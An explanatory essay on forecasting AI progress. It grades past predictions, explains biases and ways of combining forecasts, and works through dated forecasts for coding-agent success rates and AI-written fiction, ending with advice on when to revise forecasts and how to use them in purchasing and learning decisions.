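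The State of AI Report has published about ten predictions a year since 2018 and grades every one, so it can show how often such predictions come true, which a handful of famous cases can't. Of 69 graded forecasts, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is 48% fully right, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. In the latest batch, only two of ten were fully right.

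A coin toss is a poor benchmark for these percentages because most of the forecasts name an unusual event that has to happen within a year. Predicting that nothing unusual would happen could score higher but would be less informative. The forecasts also come without probabilities, so nobody can say whether the forecasters were overconfident. As a starting point, bold one-year forecasts from this source have come true roughly half the time.

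Accuracy varied by subject. Among the 59 forecasts made up to 2024, those about products and company behaviour scored 75% with half credit, those about research 63%, and those about investment 38%, though only four were about investment. With the 2025 batch included, there are five forecasts about media, which score 50%, or 30% if the song counts as a miss.

By the report's own assessment, its missed predictions were mostly wrong about timing. In 2023 it predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, which happened later. An error like this matters far more in a forecast for the next one or two years than in one for the next ten.

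Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, published a quiz asking readers how likely various developments in AI were. Their answers gave him probabilities, which the State of AI Report leaves out. When he graded the first answers in 2025, he found that respondents were overconfident.

Overconfidence worsens the score of even a forecaster who is usually right. Suppose a person gives 95% to each of 20 statements and 15 come true. Their average Brier score is 0.23. With the same knowledge, saying 75% each time would have given a better score, 0.19. Not all forecasters are overconfident. The AI Digest participants' 80% intervals for benchmarks were about the right width, but these participants followed the field closely.

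### Which predictions people remember

Taylor's collection contains 12 graded predictions about 2025. One was right, one was partly right, and nine of the ten wrong ones overestimated AI. This seems to contradict the benchmark surveys, where forecasts were more often too low.

Much of the difference comes from how predictions get onto the list. One person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37.2%, but less than a year later Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, came within a point of 75%. Somebody who expected that score only in 2030 would have been further off, in the other direction, but wouldn't appear on a list of predictions about 2025. A prediction that something will happen by a certain date can fail only by being too early, so a list made up mostly of such predictions will make forecasters seem to expect progress too soon, whether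 or not they do. A list made up mostly of predictions that something won't happen has the opposite problem.

Another reason, according to Taylor, is that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make striking predictions about the near future. Readers remember the most striking ones. A forecast that coding scores will rise another ten points gets little attention when it comes true, while the "90% of the code" prediction is still famous. Vague predictions also survive, because their supporters can keep finding new ways in which they came true.

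Many of the predictions people remember also come from those with something to gain. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells a coding tool, and both Anthropic and OpenAI raise money on expectations of fast progress. Professional sceptics have reputations to protect too. People with a stake can still be right, and company leaders see models before the public does. Redwood Research suggests asking these leaders for predictions about the next 3 to 12 months with clear criteria, and giving them credit for admitting misses.

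Self-grading also fails in less obvious ways. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) grades a prediction that a post written almost entirely by AI would receive at least 30 upvotes on the forum LessWrong in 2022. The grade was "probably D", but the author admits to not having looked very hard for such a post.

Even an honest forecaster can choose a margin of error that makes their record look good. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That would be impressive accuracy for a ten-year forecast, but an error of two years in a two-year forecast could mean that the predicted event had already happened when the forecast was made, or was still two years away when it came due.

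## Combining the evidence into a forecast and revising it

A forecaster who writes down every step can later find which one was wrong. The procedure has six steps, and each one shifts or widens the result of the previous step.

1. **Trend.** Take the latest result on the chosen measure and extend its recent growth to the date in the question.
2. **Causes.** Change the growth rate only for causes that will become stronger or weaker than they were during the trend.
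3. **Real work.** If the trend comes from a benchmark, lower the result by the gap between tests and real work. If it comes from real requests, allow for the share that no tool could complete.
4. **Other forecasters.** Move part of the way towards other people's forecasts, and less far if their recent forecasts on the subject were wrong.
5. **Range.** Widen the range until it would have covered most past errors.
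6. **Percentiles.** Write down the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, with the date and the assumptions.

### How to combine several forecasts

For combining forecasts of a quantity, such as a benchmark score, the median is usually the safest choice because one wild guess hardly affects it. For a probability, taking the geometric mean of the odds gives more weight to confident forecasters than a plain average does. If three people give 60%, 80% and 95%, their odds are 1.5, 4 and 19. The geometric mean of those odds is about 4.8, which converts to a probability of 83%, compared with 78% from averaging the three probabilities.

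An averaged forecast reliably beats the typical member of the group. If the event happens, the three people's Brier scores (lower is better) average 0.068, while the average of their forecasts scores 0.047. The gain of about 0.02 is the same if the event doesn't happen, because it equals the variance of the three forecasts. People who all agree therefore gain nothing by averaging. The best member of the group may still do better than the averaged forecast.

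An average of several people's probability forecasts is often too cautious, because each person lacks information that the others have and so stays closer to 50%. Moving the average further from 50% is called extremizing. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, for one common kind of average, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) finds that extremizing has a similar advantage over plain averaging for estimates of quantities.

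A correction that makes an average forecast more extreme should push it away from the event's usual frequency, which may not be 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a place where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the correction should be upwards. Most forecasters of AI progress read the same few charts, so they have little separate information to combine, and a forecaster can usually skip this correction.

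### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now supply some of those other forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark in which AI systems give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases of information such as share prices.

In spring 2026, superforecasters still outscored the best AI on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Always answering 50% scores 50 on this scale, and perfect foresight scores 100. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary table of database questions. The Forecasting Research Institute considers the results more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters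 than with AI leading them.

However, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from predictions superforecasters made in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. The institute agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Another weakness of market questions is that ForecastBench shows the AI systems the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the site as of 11 August had done worse than the price they saw. None, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. Where an active market exists, it is hard to do better than copying its price.

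Live contests avoid comparing AI with old human scores. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests, but the forecaster who wrote it now thinks AI is close to human performance.

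This progress was also a good test of trend extension. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a linear trend to project that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, narrowed that to November. If the July result holds up, that projection was about four months too late. In early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028.

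AI systems have been much less accurate about AI itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, and lists this as one case where they underestimated AI progress. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because it then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would lead to. An AI forecaster is therefore most useful for collecting past data and finding flaws in a question's wording, and its probability should count as one estimate among several.

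### Coding agents on tasks of four to eight hours

The two forecasts below are illustrations, and readers can replace any assumption they disagree with. The first is for research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and it predicts the share that OpenAI's agents will complete on their own. That share rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October.

1. **Trend.** Assume that 10% of requests are too vague or too broken for any agent, so the ceiling is 90%. The ratio of successes to avoidable failures rose from 0.13/0.77 = 0.17 to 0.35/0.55 = 0.64 in seven months, a pace of almost tenfold a year. Extending OpenAI's 50% time horizon instead, with its doubling time of five months, gives only about threefold. The central assumption is fivefold. Tenfold is probably too high because the mix of tasks has changed. Infobae reports that in October each researcher ran 11 times as much agent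 work as in May.
2. **Causes.** The trend comes entirely from 2026, so it already includes AI's help with research. Tighter funding could mean an eighth fewer doublings in 2028, which lowers that year's growth to 5^(7/8), or about 4.1-fold.
3. **Real work.** These are real requests, so no benchmark discount applies. For December 2027, the ratio is 0.64 × 5^(14/12) ≈ 4.2, and the share is 0.9 × 4.2/5.2, or 73%. For December 2028 the ratio is about 17 and the share 85%.
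4. **Other forecasters.** Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected METR's 80% horizon to go from 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2028, a doubling every 15 months or so. At that pace OpenAI's share would reach only about 45% and then 54%. Their forecast for 2026 is almost certainly too low, so they get a fifth of the weight. Averaging the odds gives 68% and 80%.
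5. **Range.** In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median forecasts for four benchmarks were wrong by factors of 1.0, 1.7, 1.8 and 2.8 in the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. Allow a factor of 3 either way for 2027 and 6 for 2028, since errors in the growth rate compound.
6. **Percentiles.** The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 46%, 68% and 81% for December 2027, and 51%, 80% and 92% for December 2028. The last figure would be 88% with a fixed ceiling, but the ceiling may be above 90%.

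The table shows the median under other growth rates, after the fourth step.

| Yearly growth in the ratio | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold (slower) | 59% | 73% |
| Fivefold | 68% | 80% |
| Tenfold (faster) | 76% | 84% |

By 2028, the forecast depends more on the ceiling than on the growth rate. Before adjusting for other forecasters' predictions, fivefold growth gives 76% with a ceiling of 80% and 94% with no ceiling. Finding out how many requests the tools have no chance of completing would therefore improve the 2028 forecast more than a better estimate of the growth rate.

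A forecaster can also use the same steps to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether OpenAI will report at least 67.5% for October 2027. The steps give a median of about 64% for that month, so the chance of at least 67.5% is about 40%.

TechRadar reports that an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agents a day in October. Other teams may not use agents that heavily, so they should start their forecasts from their own success rate.

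### AI short fiction against a professional's

The second forecast is the share of blind comparisons in which expert readers will prefer an AI story to one by a professional writer. Both stories are complete and about 2,000 words long, and the AI story comes from the best public model, given an ordinary prompt.

1. **Trend.** Nobody seems to have run exactly this test, so even the baseline is an estimate. Writers with MFA training preferred passages by prompted 2024 models to those of MFA-trained writers about 27% of the time, which puts the models 173 Elo points behind. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o suggests a gain of about 60 points a year, or 120 points by late 2026. Subtract 120 again for the harder test, which assumes that experts would choose a professional's story over a student's two times in three. That leaves the baseline at 27%.
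2. **Causes.** Prose has no automatic check, so the speed-up seen in coding doesn't apply. The yearly gain stays at 60 points.
3. **Real readers.** Subtract 20 points a year because experts may become quicker to notice, and dislike, AI mannerisms. The net gain is 40 points a year.
4. **Other forecasters.** The nearest published forecast concerns bestselling novels, which is too different to use.
5. **Range.** Allow 150 points either way for 2027 and 200 for 2028. This is a judgment, since there is no record of past errors. The small comparison behind the 60 points is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 250.
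6. **Percentiles.** The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 16%, 32% and 52% for December 2027, and 16%, 37% and 65% for December 2028.

| Net gain per year | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None (slower) | 27% | 27% |
| 40 points | 32% | 37% |
| 115 points (faster) | 42% | 58% |

In the faster case, a company gives a general model the full improvement that GPT-4o gained from fine-tuning on single authors. The choice of trend changes the 2028 forecast by 31 percentage points for stories, compared with 11 for coding. On these assumptions, there is slightly more than a one-in-four chance that experts will prefer the AI story more than half the time in December 2028.

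Much of the uncertainty is about how well the tools perform today. Running the test now with 200 pairs of stories would measure that baseline to within about six or seven points.

### When to revise, and by how much

Both forecasts already assume a steady supply of better models. A new release is a reason to revise only if it is better or worse than the forecast implied for that date, and the size of the revision depends on how noisy the new result is:

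weight on the new result = F² / (F² + M²)

F is the uncertainty of the forecast and M is the uncertainty of the measurement.

For example, the predecessor of Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 4.9 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the next model, two and a half months later, would have reached about 7.5 hours. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but its interval of 5 to 66 hours corresponds to an uncertainty of about 0.9 doublings. If the forecast was uncertain by 0.6 doublings, the new result gets a weight of about 30%, which raises the estimate from 7.5 hours to 8.6.

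Two months later, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with the roughly 12 hours implied by the revised forecast. This second surprise in the same direction was a good reason to raise the forecast again. Todd still treated Mythos as a single data point, partly because an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the result.

The sizes below are rough, and those in percentage points refer to the coding forecast for December 2027.

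| New evidence | What to change | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| A new model family | The growth rate | About 30% of the surprise after one noisy test, and more once a second independent test agrees |
| A replaced benchmark | The baseline and the trend, recalculated from models that took both versions | Leave the median alone until several models have both scores, and widen the range |
| A halted release or training run | The months of progress lost | 1 point down for two weeks, about 12 for six months |
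| A field trial on similar work | The success rate or the discount for real work | About 60% of the way to the trial's result |

A halt in development often delays progress by less than its full length. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it further restricted its Astra model, and the computing power used for models of that class fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reports that about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. It still released GPT-6 Astra in September.

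The 60% weight for a field trial assumes that the trial has 200 tasks, which gives a sampling error of about 3.5 points, and that differences between the trial's work and one's own add another 10 points of uncertainty. The forecast is uncertain by about 14 points, so the trial should get more weight. A trial with 20 tasks, or one that used last year's tools, should get much less.

Forecasters can easily count the same news twice. Many people sharply revised their forecasts in November when METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up about 1.9-fold. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold six weeks earlier. Anyone who had already taken that estimate into account needed to update only for the increase from 1.5 to 1.9.

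Forecasters should also decide in advance what evidence would make them forecast slower growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. METR's November estimate of growth was still about tenfold a year. Someone who expects the slowdown in 2027 could commit to switching to the slower trend if two METR updates in a row give a doubling time above six months.

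Checking the forecast every three months is enough, and some revisions should lower it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The second time, 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much.

### Buying, contracts and skills

A forecast helps with a decision only if some plausible result would change what the person does, so the first step is to calculate the break-even point.

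Suppose a team is deciding whether to buy a coding agent now or wait, and agents currently complete 25% of its six-hour tasks. Instructions and review take an hour and a half per task, and running the agent costs as much as 0.4 hours of wages. The agent pays for itself at a success rate of (1.5 + 0.4)/6, or 32%. If the team's success rate grows like OpenAI's, it will reach 32% in two to four months under any of the three trends, so the team should run another trial in spring and doesn't need to decide which trend is right. If instructions and review took three hours, the break-even rate would be 57% and the wait would be 8 to 16 months, so the choice of trend would matter a great deal.

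Suppose a tool costs $100 a month, and a one-year contract takes off 20%, saving $240. Suppose also that a rival's better tool would be worth an extra $100 a month and would arrive, on average, halfway through the year. A buyer locked into the contract would then lose $600 on average, so the contract is worth signing only if the chance of such a rival is below 240/600, or 40%. The leading model has changed within weeks in late 2026, so paying monthly looks better. A contract that includes new models from several companies removes most of this risk.

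A forecast can help someone decide whether to learn a skill or delegate the work to agents. For example, a skill might take 100 hours to learn and then save five hours a month. It would save 60 hours if agents made it unnecessary after one year, or 180 hours if they took three. If those are the only two possibilities, learning the skill saves time on average unless the chance of the one-year outcome is above two-thirds. In the median coding forecast for December 2028, agents leave one task in five unfinished or wrong, so a programmer who delegates the work still needs to know enough to check it. Someone learning to write fiction for expert readers has more time before agents make the skill unnecessary, since the median forecast for the end of 2028 has those readers choosing the professional's story in more than 60% of comparisons.
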